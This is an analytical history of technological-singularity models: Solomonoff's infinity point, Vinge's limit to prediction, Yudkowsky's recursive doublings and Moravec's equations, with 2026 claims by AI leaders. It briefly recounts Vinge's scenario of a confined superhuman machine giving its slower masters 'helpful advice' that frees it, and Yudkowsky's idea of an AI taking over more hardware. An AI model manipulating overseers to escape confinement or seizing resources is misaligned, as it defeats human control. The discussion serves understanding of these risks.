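A limit of 1,000 removes the infinity but delays the community of 100 by only about five months. A limit of 10 delays it by more than ninety years. For the community to reach 100 within eleven years, as Solomonoff thought very likely, computing must be able to improve by a factor of about 2,000 after the start. His forecast is therefore much more robust than the infinity, though it still requires a large improvement in hardware.

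The speed of improvement is a bigger worry than the total amount. At a community size of 100, the cost of computing halves every two weeks, and each halving has to reach the machines on sale before the next begins. Hall pointed out that progress in chips depends on slow physical steps, such as building chipmaking equipment and transporting raw materials and finished machines. Any of these would become a bottleneck if everything else sped up.

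The equations can include this limit too. If no halving can take less than a year, however many researchers are at work, growth becomes roughly exponential once the community passes 4, and there is no infinity point, as Ord's theorem about minimum times requires. The community still reaches Solomonoff's factor of 100, but after 13.7 years instead of 10.9.

### More researchers, fewer results from each

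Solomonoff worried about the fall in computing costs but not about the more questionable assumption that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip about every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

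It took 18 times as many researchers just to keep the doubling time at two years. The progress equation implies that this increase should have cut it to about six weeks.

An obvious repair is to let each improvement make the next one harder to find:

d(ln x)/dt = Acx^(−b)

Here b measures how quickly research gets harder. With b = 0, the equation is Solomonoff's. With b = 1, doubling x doubles the number of researchers needed to maintain the same percentage growth.

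The derivation goes as before. Dividing by the spending equation gives x^b dx = (A/R)c dc, and adding up both sides gives

x^(1+b) = 1 + (1 + b)A(c² − 1)/(2R).

For a large community, x grows as c^(2/(1+b)), and so does dc/dt, which equals Rx. c therefore becomes infinite at a finite date if this exponent is above 1, that is, if b is below 1. At b = 1 the growth becomes exponential, and at higher values of b it is slower than exponential.

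The chip figures give an estimate of b. If density doubles at a constant pace, cx^(−b) has to stay constant, so b is the number of doublings in research effort divided by the number of doublings in density. An 18-fold rise in effort is 4.2 doublings. Density that doubles every two years doubles 21.5 times from 1971 to 2014. The ratio is 0.19, close to the 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues report for chips. They estimate that b is about 3 for the productivity of the whole American economy.

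The table shows what each value does to Solomonoff's case of R = 0.1.

| b | Years until the community reaches 100 | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Solomonoff) | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 (chips) | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| 1 | 36 | never |
| 3 (whole economy) | 133 | never |

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find refutes Solomonoff's progress equation, but his infinity still occurs, about three and a half years later. Chip research got harder, but the gains were so large that this hardly mattered. Research effort rose eighteenfold while chip density rose roughly three-million-fold. If computing had behaved like the economy as a whole, even the factor of 100 would have taken more than a century.

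The estimate depends on what counts as progress. Solomonoff's x is computing per dollar, not transistors per chip. If costs had halved only every four years, as he assumed, b would be 0.39, still well below 1.

The result also depends on what counts as effort, and is less certain on this point. Hall's figures for the American chip industry seem to contradict the 18-fold rise, since the number of employees outside production fell from 93,000 in 1997 to 62,000 in 2007 while performance per dollar kept accelerating. This is partly because the figures leave out the rest of the world, and Hall noted that the industry had expanded considerably in Asia. But he also gave much of the credit to design automation, software that lays out chips too complicated for people to design by hand.

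If software did part of the designers' work, the true research effort rose by more than a factor of 18, and b is higher than 0.19. How much higher depends on the software's share of the work, which nobody has a good way to measure. This matters especially for Solomonoff's model, because his extra researchers are all machines.

Research also needs laboratories and equipment. If these stay fixed while the number of researchers grows, the rate of progress might be proportional to c^λ, with λ (lambda) below 1. The same steps then show that the equations still produce an infinity only if b is smaller than λ. With b at 0.19, doubling the researchers alone would have to speed up progress by more than about 14 percent. That isn't a demanding condition, though a chip industry short of factories might not meet it.

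Özkural (2013), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, gave a different reason for a low λ. Researchers who do not share their results waste time duplicating each other's work, as when several people independently make the same invention. He wanted free software licences and patent reform, and thought that intellectual property law could become a serious bottleneck after milestone F. His point matters less for the infinity if duplicated work held back human researchers to the same degree in the past, because the chip data then imply a proportionally lower b, and b stays below λ.

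### Two experts in one head

In afterthoughts written too late to change the paper, Solomonoff said his estimate of the 1985 cost of brain-sized hardware might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. If the cost halved every four years, that would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. But he also thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community, by at least the same factor and probably far more, so the second error would at least offset the first.

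Solomonoff believed that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n. Two scientists who work separately produce about twice as much as one, but two who communicate well produce far more, even though speech carries very little information at a time and neither has much access to the other's unspoken concepts. The parts of one large machine could have rapid access to each other in full detail, so he preferred "two experts in the same head" to a pair who merely shared a room.

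This amounts to a λ above 1, which would make the infinity come sooner. If output rose as the square of capacity, the infinity for R = 0.1 would come after 6.9 years instead of 11. It would also still occur at a much higher b, up to 2.

Solomonoff offered no measurements to support this. His argument gives a good reason to expect one large machine to outperform many small ones with the same total capacity, but it doesn't show that output keeps rising faster than capacity as the machine grows, which a λ above 1 requires. Good had considered the opposite possibility, that a brain above a certain size becomes too hard to organize.

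### The forecast and the hardware of 2025

Solomonoff expected hardware with the computing power of a brain to cost about $10,000 in 2025. Checking this requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and estimates differ by factors of thousands. Hall and Özkural both used 100 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs slightly more than that in ordinary single-precision arithmetic. A complete computer costs more, so by this standard the real price was a few thousand dollars. Solomonoff's figure was very close for a forecast made forty years ahead.

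Solomonoff got there through two large errors that nearly cancelled. Hall calculated that computing had become 152,000 times cheaper in the 26 years or so between 1985 and his chapter. At that rate, the cost halved about every 18 months, rather than every four years as Solomonoff had assumed. Hall also put the price of a human-level machine in 2013 at $1 million. These figures imply that the same computing power would have cost more than $100 billion in 1985. That is over ten thousand times Solomonoff's guess, whereas in his afterthoughts he had allowed for an error of a factor of ten.

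Others who extrapolated computing power to the level of a brain arrived at widely different dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computing power needed to train a brain rather than run one, gave a median date of 2050. The AI Futures Project credits Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg with pioneering the method, but Solomonoff had used a simple form of it three years before Moravec's first forecast.

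The assumption that Solomonoff trusted least has therefore held up best. Hall's figures and the price of the card imply that computing has become more than ten million times cheaper since 1985, which exceeds the factor of nine million that Solomonoff's scenario requires by the time the community reaches 100. The improvement came a decade early and without an artificial research community to produce it.

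The milestones came in a different order from the one Solomonoff expected. In 2013 Hall wrote that only A had occurred. Computers have since passed D, and the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations shows that they have reached E in at least some of mathematics. But nobody has the general theory of problem solving that Solomonoff meant by B and thought would have to come first. Hall had predicted that working AI would precede its theory, just as engineers built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the principles of thermodynamics.

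Solomonoff's budget of $10 million a year now looks like the strangest part of his forecast, because technology companies spend thousands of times as much on computers for AI. At $100 billion a year and the prices he projected for 2025, R would be 1,000, and his equations would put the infinity only two months after the start.

This has not happened, and neither the price of hardware nor a lack of money can explain why. The most likely reason is that c has not grown as the spending equation requires. The equation counts every brain's worth of hardware as one more computer scientist working to make computing cheaper. Real AI hardware is mostly used for other things, such as answering customers' questions, and a machine that can do part of a researcher's job is not yet another researcher. Even if it were, the chips for the next generation would take months to make, so an infinity within two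 months was never possible.

### Özkural's condition

The computer scientist Eray Özkural, who had corresponded with Solomonoff, kept the name "infinity point" but changed the starting condition from a comparison of hardware prices with a budget to a comparison of the energy that computers and brains use. He put the human brain at about 5 trillion operations a second per watt, and Nvidia's Fermi processors, current when he was writing in 2011, at about 6 billion. If efficiency improved by 85 percent a year, as Nvidia projected, computers would match the brain's efficiency in about 12 years, by 2023. If it doubled every 18 months, the longer-run trend, they would match it in 2026.

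After that, he argued, simulated brains could think faster than people and use less energy, even if every other approach to AI had failed. Cheaper intellectual work would then spread for ordinary economic reasons, and technical progress might accelerate very rapidly.

Both dates have arrived. In the kind of arithmetic that Özkural's figure for Fermi refers to, the RTX 5090, which draws up to 575 watts, performs about 0.18 trillion operations a second per watt. That is 30 times better than Fermi but still about 27 times worse than his figure for the brain. Today's AI models mostly use lower-precision arithmetic, which narrows the gap considerably, but whether it would be good enough for simulating a brain is unknown. Özkural's forecast was also conditional on projects to simulate a human brain, which people have not learned to do.

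He described the infinity point as "exponentially accelerating" progress without limit in a short, finite time. Exponential growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, and Solomonoff's equations do so only because their growth is hyperbolic. Özkural's efficiency condition includes no feedback. It specifies when machine labour becomes cheap to run, but not how much faster computing would then improve. Like Solomonoff, though, he expected only a finite factor of improvement in practice.

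## Vernor Vinge: the singularity as a limit to prediction

Two years before Solomonoff published his infinity point, which is a date in an equation, Vernor Vinge had begun to use the word "singularity" for a limit on what people can foresee. Vinge taught in the department of mathematical sciences at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes him as recalling that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote about the idea in a short column for the magazine Omni.

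Vinge argued in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and what followed would be beyond human understanding. He believed this prospect already troubled some science-fiction writers, because it ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future. Writers who set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

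This difficulty has little to do with growth. A novelist can describe a spaceship a million times faster than today's, because the people aboard still think like people today. The novelist would find it much harder to write the thoughts of a character far cleverer than themselves.

Vinge got around the problem in stories he wrote between 1984 and 1986. Stewart Brand (1999) summarizes the plot in an essay also called *The Singularity*. The characters spend the crucial years sealed outside time and come out to find that everyone else has vanished. They work out that innovations that once took years had started to take months, then days, before the record stops. Shrinking intervals like these suggest a finite-time blow-up, but the characters are puzzled by the disappearance, not by how large any quantity became.

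### The NASA paper of 1993

Vinge gave the full argument at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
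- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge expected success within thirty years, mainly because of that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

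Like Good, Vinge expected a runaway because better minds would design better minds. He added that they would do so "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this change with the emergence of human thought. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while people can try them out in their heads, often thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would open a similar gap between themselves and people. He thought developments that people expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century.

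That is a finite speed-up of about ten thousand times. Vinge called the process "an exponential runaway" but gave no equation for it. Time scales that keep getting shorter can still add up to an infinite total, so his argument doesn't establish an infinity, and he didn't say that it did. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he required exponential hardware growth to continue only long enough to create humanity's successors.

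Vinge called the event a singularity because it was "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Elsewhere in the paper he compared its approach to a shock wave in a fast-moving gas. The comparison suits his argument, since a shock wave on a wing is an abrupt change that involves no infinite force.

Vinge credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway" and, unlike many later writers, quoted Good's condition that the machine be docile. But he thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also quoted Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and an "essential singularity", but concluded that von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it technology would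 only produce more riches than people could absorb.

### Unlimited growth and unforeseeable minds

Vinge's paper makes two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that progress will speed up, perhaps without limit. The second is that people cannot model minds greater than their own, which limits what they can predict.

A quantity can grow to infinity and still be perfectly predictable until it gets there. A hyperbola, for example, has an exact value at every moment before the date when it becomes infinite. Solomonoff's research community also becomes infinite, but its machines are no cleverer than the people they copy, and a human reader with enough time could follow the work of any one of them.

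Unpredictability doesn't require growth in intelligence either. Suppose engineers build one machine that is cleverer than any person, and governments then ban further improvements to that or any other machine. Its intelligence stays constant, but people still can't list its discoveries in advance.

Ordinary human discoveries are hard to predict for a similar reason. Nobody in 1900 could have described how a transistor works without more or less inventing it. People were already unable to foresee the content of future discoveries before there were computers, so if Vinge is claiming something new, it has to be that they will lose the ability to foresee even the broad consequences.

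Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years would probably not produce one human insight. Forecasters would fail to predict a weakly superhuman mind only because they ran out of time, but a strongly superhuman one might have thoughts they could never follow.

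### Predicting a stronger chess player

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, used chess to explain the strong version of Vinge's claim. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. To always predict Deep Blue's next move, you must be able to play as well as it does, because you could make each predicted move yourself.

This is right about exact moves, but it leaves a great deal that a weaker player can predict. The best-known rating system in chess, the Elo system, gives the stronger player an expected score of

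1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points, the expected score is 0.91. With 800 points it is 0.99. Someone who knows the ratings and nothing else about chess can therefore predict the result with great confidence.

A spectator can be nearly certain that the stronger player will win and still have almost no chance of predicting every move. Suppose the spectator has a 90 percent chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, which is generous. The chance of guessing forty in a row is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent. At 50 percent a move, it is about one in a trillion.

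The rules of chess also limit even the strongest player. A bishop never leaves the colour of its starting square, and a player with only a king left cannot win. The laws of physics would constrain a superhuman mind in the same way, so forecasters could rule out some futures without understanding its plans.

The chess forecast is easy for two reasons that might not hold in Vinge's case. First, ratings summarize many past games, and there is no such record of contests between humanity and a much greater mind. Second, the forecaster knows that the stronger player wants to win. A spectator who did not know whether Deep Blue was playing to win or to lose could not predict the result, and its great strength would make the uncertainty worse. Forecasting what a superhuman machine will bring about therefore depends heavily on knowing its aims, which its builders might not know.

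Deep Blue is also a better example of weak superhumanity than of strong. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second. A person working through its program by hand, at one position a second, would need about six years to reproduce one second of its search and over a thousand years to reproduce a three-minute move. Its programmers understood the method, but people cannot carry it out fast enough to predict the move.

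Vinge himself predicted outcomes without predicting the steps to them, as one can in chess. He argued that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine, and asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Ten years for the prisoners would be about five minutes for the masters. Vinge did not know what the advice would be, but he was confident that it would work, which is a more sensible position than claiming that nobody can predict anything about such minds.

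### The singularity and the event horizon

People who explain the technological singularity by comparing it to a black hole often confuse the hole's event horizon with its singularity. The event horizon is a surface, and nothing inside it can escape, not even light. The singularity is at the centre, where, according to general relativity, the curvature of space-time is infinite. In a non-rotating black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon has a radius of about 3 kilometres.

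Nothing physical becomes infinite at the horizon. The usual formula for space-time around such a hole contains the term 1/(1 − R/r), where R is the radius of the horizon and r measures distance from the centre. This term is infinite at r = R, but physicists can remove that infinity by choosing different coordinates. A standard measure of curvature that does not depend on the coordinates, 12R²/r⁶, is finite at the horizon. It becomes infinite only at r = 0, and no change of coordinates can remove that infinity.

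A traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon. If the hole at the centre of our galaxy did not rotate, the traveller would reach the singularity at most about a minute after crossing the horizon. Physicists outside could not watch, but they could calculate most of what happened in that minute, because the known laws of physics still apply inside. At the singularity, the calculation fails. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future" would break down there.

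In 1983 Vinge compared the limit to prediction to the singularity at the centre of a black hole, where calculation fails. The centre was the right choice in one respect, because people receive no information from the future and have to calculate it, and Vinge claims that this calculation will fail. Later writers preferred the event horizon. Brand described events decades away as lying "beyond the imagined event horizon", where people treat them as unknowable, and Yudkowsky named Vinge's whole position "Event Horizon".

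The horizon at sea is a closer match to Vinge's idea than either part of a black hole. Its distance depends on the observer, and is about 5 kilometres for someone standing on the beach and 25 kilometres for someone 50 metres up. The failure of prediction Vinge described likewise depends on who is making the forecast, and a superhuman forecaster might avoid it. General relativity, by contrast, fails at the centre of a black hole for everyone who uses it, however intelligent they are.

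### Kurzweil's date and Yudkowsky's three schools

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would occur in 2045. According to the encyclopedia on the discussion site LessWrong, he projects exponential trends such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed and gene sequencing. In some cases he lets the growth rate itself rise exponentially, which gives a much steeper curve that is still finite at every date.

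In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year in which newly created machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. If that power doubled every year, a threshold of a million would have put the singularity in about 2035, and a threshold of a trillion in about 2055. An exponential curve stays finite and has no special point, so somebody has to choose one, whereas the equation for a hyperbola fixes the date at which it becomes infinite.

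Kurzweil's method also assumes that the future is fairly predictable, which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's view. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed such ideas together into "Singularity paste". In September 2007 he separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
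| Event Horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | The future after that is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement leads to more than one other, and superintelligence arrives rapidly | Good, Yudkowsky |

According to Yudkowsky, the schools' core claims support each other, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which the Event Horizon school calls impossible, and assuming that those minds won't speed up progress, which the Intelligence Explosion school denies. The strong claims of these two schools also conflict, since nobody can predict a rapid ascent if the future is absolutely unpredictable. That conflict disappears if the future is not completely unpredictable,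 as the chess example suggests.

None of the three schools depends on an infinity. Even the strong claim about an intelligence explosion is Turing's condition for a chain reaction, and Yudkowsky expected the process to go far beyond human ability before it reached physical limits.

### If the singularity does not happen

Vinge took the possibility that he was wrong more seriously than many of his readers did. In 1993 he described a workshop held the previous year. One minority there thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another suspected they might be ten billion times too weak. If the gap was that large, he wrote, the singularity might never come. Hardware would become too complicated for people to design, and progress would level off.

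He developed this into a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). It begins by restating his view that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term planning impractical. If there is no singularity, planning beyond the next fifty years becomes worthwhile again.

Vinge thought software problems were the most plausible reason the singularity might not happen. In his "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario, large software projects fail so badly that customers stop wanting more powerful computers. Manufacturers slow down, Moore's law ends without reaching any physical barrier, and materials research stagnates, partly for lack of new computers. Slower progress in computers thus slows the research needed to improve them, the reverse of the usual feedback loop. In the scenario, the singularity still has not happened by 2040.

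Vinge described three futures that might follow. One is a return to the threat of nuclear war between great powers, and another is a long golden age with a smaller and richer population. In the third, which he found much more plausible than the golden age, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He urged people to settle space as insurance. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

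Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams has not arrived. It depended on programmers being unable to make good use of better hardware, but AI companies now buy all the computing power they can get. One symptom he listed was that human engineers would still create software, whereas AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. His favourite explanation for why the singularity might not happen therefore no longer holds, though others still could. The period in which he expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear ends in 2030.

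### The claims of 2026

Several heads of AI companies now describe the singularity as present or very near. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has given different accounts of its timing. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). On another podcast, released on 6 December, he said humanity was only "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

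In the 2025 essay, Altman seems to mean a point of no return. He remarks that things are "much less weird" than they should be, which is what a traveller crossing the horizon of a large black hole would find. He also forecasts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, so he did not think he had lost the ability to predict. ABC News explains his July remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself, but that definition is the reporter's, and Altman's quoted words do not define the term.

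Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more explicit when he told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 that "the singularity is here". In the text, published in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His evidence includes AI's contributions to famous mathematical problems, viruses designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also reports that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

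Clark quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but his evidence fits the school Yudkowsky calls Accelerating Change much better. He was giving economists a numerical forecast. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), reports that Anthropic's most extreme scenario puts American output in 2030 at $44.4 trillion, against $33.5 trillion without extra effects from AI. An economy a third larger than expected would be astonishing, but such a precise forecast relies on economic models still working.

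He did not think AI had already taken over its own development. In May, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, had put the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. According to InternetUA's *Технологічна сингулярність вже поруч* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said in July that humanity was at the foot of the singularity. The same report noted that people still set the goals of AI research and checked its results.

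Elon Musk used the word "singularity" most loosely. On 22 November he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," which at least refers to the event Vinge thought would trigger the singularity. But Musk also welcomed people to the singularity because new driving software was supposedly 25 times safer, according to *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum post based on a news report.

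These people disagree about whether the singularity has begun, but none of them claims that anything has become infinite. Vinge expected this kind of disagreement if the singularity came slowly. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he described a "soft takeoff" that would last for years, with its beginning and end open to debate.

Altman came closest to Vinge's original meaning in December, when he called for a cap on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans, so that people could still "make good predictions about the future". A cap might preserve that ability, which depends on how much smarter the machine is than the forecaster, but it could not postpone an infinity that an equation required. Altman thought the limit could be temporary because people would get smarter too. Vinge had hoped for that too, and in 1993 he thought that enhancing people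 would probably be easier than building a superhuman machine from scratch. But he had no faith in legal limits, because he expected that if one country banned such advances, someone else would get them first.

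## Yudkowsky and Moravec: ever-shorter doublings of machine speed

Vinge expected each generation of machines to build the next one faster, but he gave no figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec supplied some in the late 1990s. Yudkowsky used a series of ever-shorter doublings of machine speed, and Moravec wrote equations that link knowledge to the speed of computers.

Yudkowsky's version began as a reply on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to improve themselves. On 16 November 1996 Yudkowsky answered that computer power doubles every two years, and that once the researchers are computers, it will double every two years of their own time. Computer power would therefore go "to infinity four years after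 computer researchers reach human equivalence". He wrote that nobody had to become any smarter, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

Two days later Yudkowsky announced an essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, which used the same arithmetic. Its main purpose was to convince readers that beings smarter than humans would be utterly incomprehensible, an idea closer to Vinge's than to Good's.

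### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Suppose the researchers run as software on the computers they are improving, and they start at human speed. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

| Doublings completed | Researchers' speed | Time they have lived through | Calendar time left until the infinity |
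|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 34 hours |
| 20 | about a million | 40 years | 2 minutes |
| 30 | about a billion | 60 years | an eighth of a second |

The total is four years because the researchers move to faster machines only when a doubling is complete. If they adopted every small improvement at once, their speed s would follow ds/dt = ((ln 2)/2)s². This is hyperbolic growth with k = 1, and it reaches infinity after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9 years.

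The countdown starts when computers match human researchers. The version of the essay that Hanson (1998) quoted in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* puts this at about 2035. A later version, which Papworth (2005) quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, puts it at 2021.

### What the schedule assumes

Yudkowsky's four-year schedule holds only if all of these are true:

- Computers can do the whole job of a hardware researcher from the first day.
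- Every doubling takes the same amount of work.
- Factories, experiments and deliveries speed up as much as the researchers do.
- Chips can go on getting faster forever.

Hanson replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show why it would double every two subjective years. In 1998 Hanson added that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown over the previous half century, but the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion. Bloom and colleagues later measured the same pattern in chip density, which doubled steadily while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold.

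On their figures, each doubling takes about 15 percent more work than the one before. Each doubling then takes 1.15/2 times as long as the last, instead of half as long, and the total is 4.7 years instead of 4. But if each doubling took twice as much work as the last, growth would be exponential, as in the repaired version of Solomonoff's equations. If the work more than doubled each time, progress would slow down, as Hanson had suggested. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong to claim that recursive Moore's law could outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up".

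Factories are a bigger problem for the schedule. Suppose the first two-year doubling takes 18 months of thinking and six months of building and testing, and only the thinking speeds up. The doublings then take 24 months, 15, 10.5, 8.25, approaching six months. Growth ends up exponential, at four times the original pace, and never reaches infinity. After four years, when Yudkowsky's researchers would be infinitely fast, these researchers would be not quite eight times as fast as humans.

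Another member of the list, Eugene Leitl, said that computing was already "in the saturation zone", partly because processors had hardly become faster at fetching data from memory. He expected a jump when large parallel machines became common, and then a halt when chip printing reached its limits. But computing has become far cheaper since 1996.

### A metaphor, not a projection

Yudkowsky backed away from the infinity within two years. He replied to Hanson's 1998 message the same day, saying he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He conceded that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever, or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He also called the scenario pessimistic because it left out improvements in intelligence.

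In August 2001 a reader calculated from the essay that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky answered that the shrinking doublings were "a metaphor, not a projection", and that they would start only once AIs could do research as well as humans. After that, he thought, intelligence would probably "go vertical" even faster than the series implied, within a couple of weeks rather than a couple of years, because the AI could improve its own software and take over more hardware. He now considers everything he wrote up to 2002 completely obsolete.

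Yudkowsky returned to the arithmetic during a long online debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky held in late 2008. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote y for the time that the researchers have lived through. If computer speed is e^y, then

dy/dt = e^y,

and the solution, y = −ln(C − t), is infinite at time C. This time he rejected the infinity outright. Unless the laws of physics are of a completely different character from the known ones, he wrote, nobody can do infinite computation in finite time.

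Yudkowsky used the equation to separate strong feedback from weak. Some people argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He proposed testing this by giving engineers at the chip maker Intel computers from ten years in the future and seeing how much faster they worked. He guessed that their next doubling would take 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. Hall's evidence on design automation suggests that Yudkowsky underrated how much engineers depend on their computers, but the test is a good one and works for any feedback loop.

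Under the equation, a temporary setback would delay the infinity only slightly, though a permanent end to progress would remove it. Suppose the researchers start at human speed in 2008, double their speed every 18 months of their own time until their calendars reach 2020, and then find nothing new for ten years of their time. By then they are running 256 times as fast as people, so the ten years take about two weeks in the outside world.

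Yudkowsky thought the exercise avoided the interesting part of the problem because it dealt with faster minds rather than better ones. He pointed out that a chimpanzee cannot do in a hundred years what a human does in 95, even though the two species share about 95 percent of their genes.

### Moravec's equations

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that computers take over research gradually. He wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed and memory of computers, and chose units that made all the constants equal to 1. He assumed that each equal addition to W multiplies V by the same factor, so that V = e^W.

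His reason was that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. A better sorting method might halve the computation needed for a job. A new processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, which are the basic switches of a chip. A new type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, these inventions would make a computer eight times as useful.

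Moravec then tried three assumptions about who produces the knowledge.

| Who adds to knowledge | Equation | Computer speed V |
|---|---|---|
| People, at a steady pace | dW/dt = 1 | e^t |
| Computers, in proportion to their speed | dW/dt = V | −1/t |
| People and computers together | dW/dt = 1 + V | 1/(e^(−t) − 1) |

With people alone, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. In the other two cases, t starts negative, and V becomes infinite when t reaches zero. The equation for computers alone is the one Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, with different letters.

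In the mixed case, V = e^W, so dV/dt equals V times dW/dt, which is V + V². Substituting u = 1/V, as with the hyperbolic curve, gives du/dt = −(u + 1), so u + 1 shrinks exponentially. If V becomes infinite at t = 0, then u + 1 = e^(−t), which is Moravec's answer.

V also measures how much computers contribute to research, with the contribution of people as the unit. The time left until the infinity is log₂(1 + 1/V) of the old doubling times. With a doubling time of two years, that gives:

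| Computers' contribution, compared with people's | Growth rate of V, compared with people working alone | Time left until the infinity |
|---|---|---|
| a thousandth | 1.001 times | 20 years |
| a tenth | 1.1 times | 6.9 years |
| equal | 2 times | 2 years |
| ten times | 11 times | 3.3 months |

Seven years before the infinity, then, computers would be improving only 10 percent faster than under an ordinary Moore's law, a difference that would be easy to miss on a graph of chip speeds. A long record of steady exponential growth therefore doesn't support Moravec's equation, but is only weak evidence against it.

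### Which link produces an infinity

Moravec called his link between knowledge (W) and speed (V) "surely too optimistic". A lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computing. He tried weaker links and was surprised by how weak they could be and still produce an infinity. The infinity remained with V = e^√W and disappeared only when speed was proportional to knowledge, V = W.

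The singularity returned when Moravec set V = W². He justified the square by assuming that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. With people still contributing at a constant rate, the equation is dW/dt = 1 + W². Its solution, W = tan t, becomes infinite at t = π/2.

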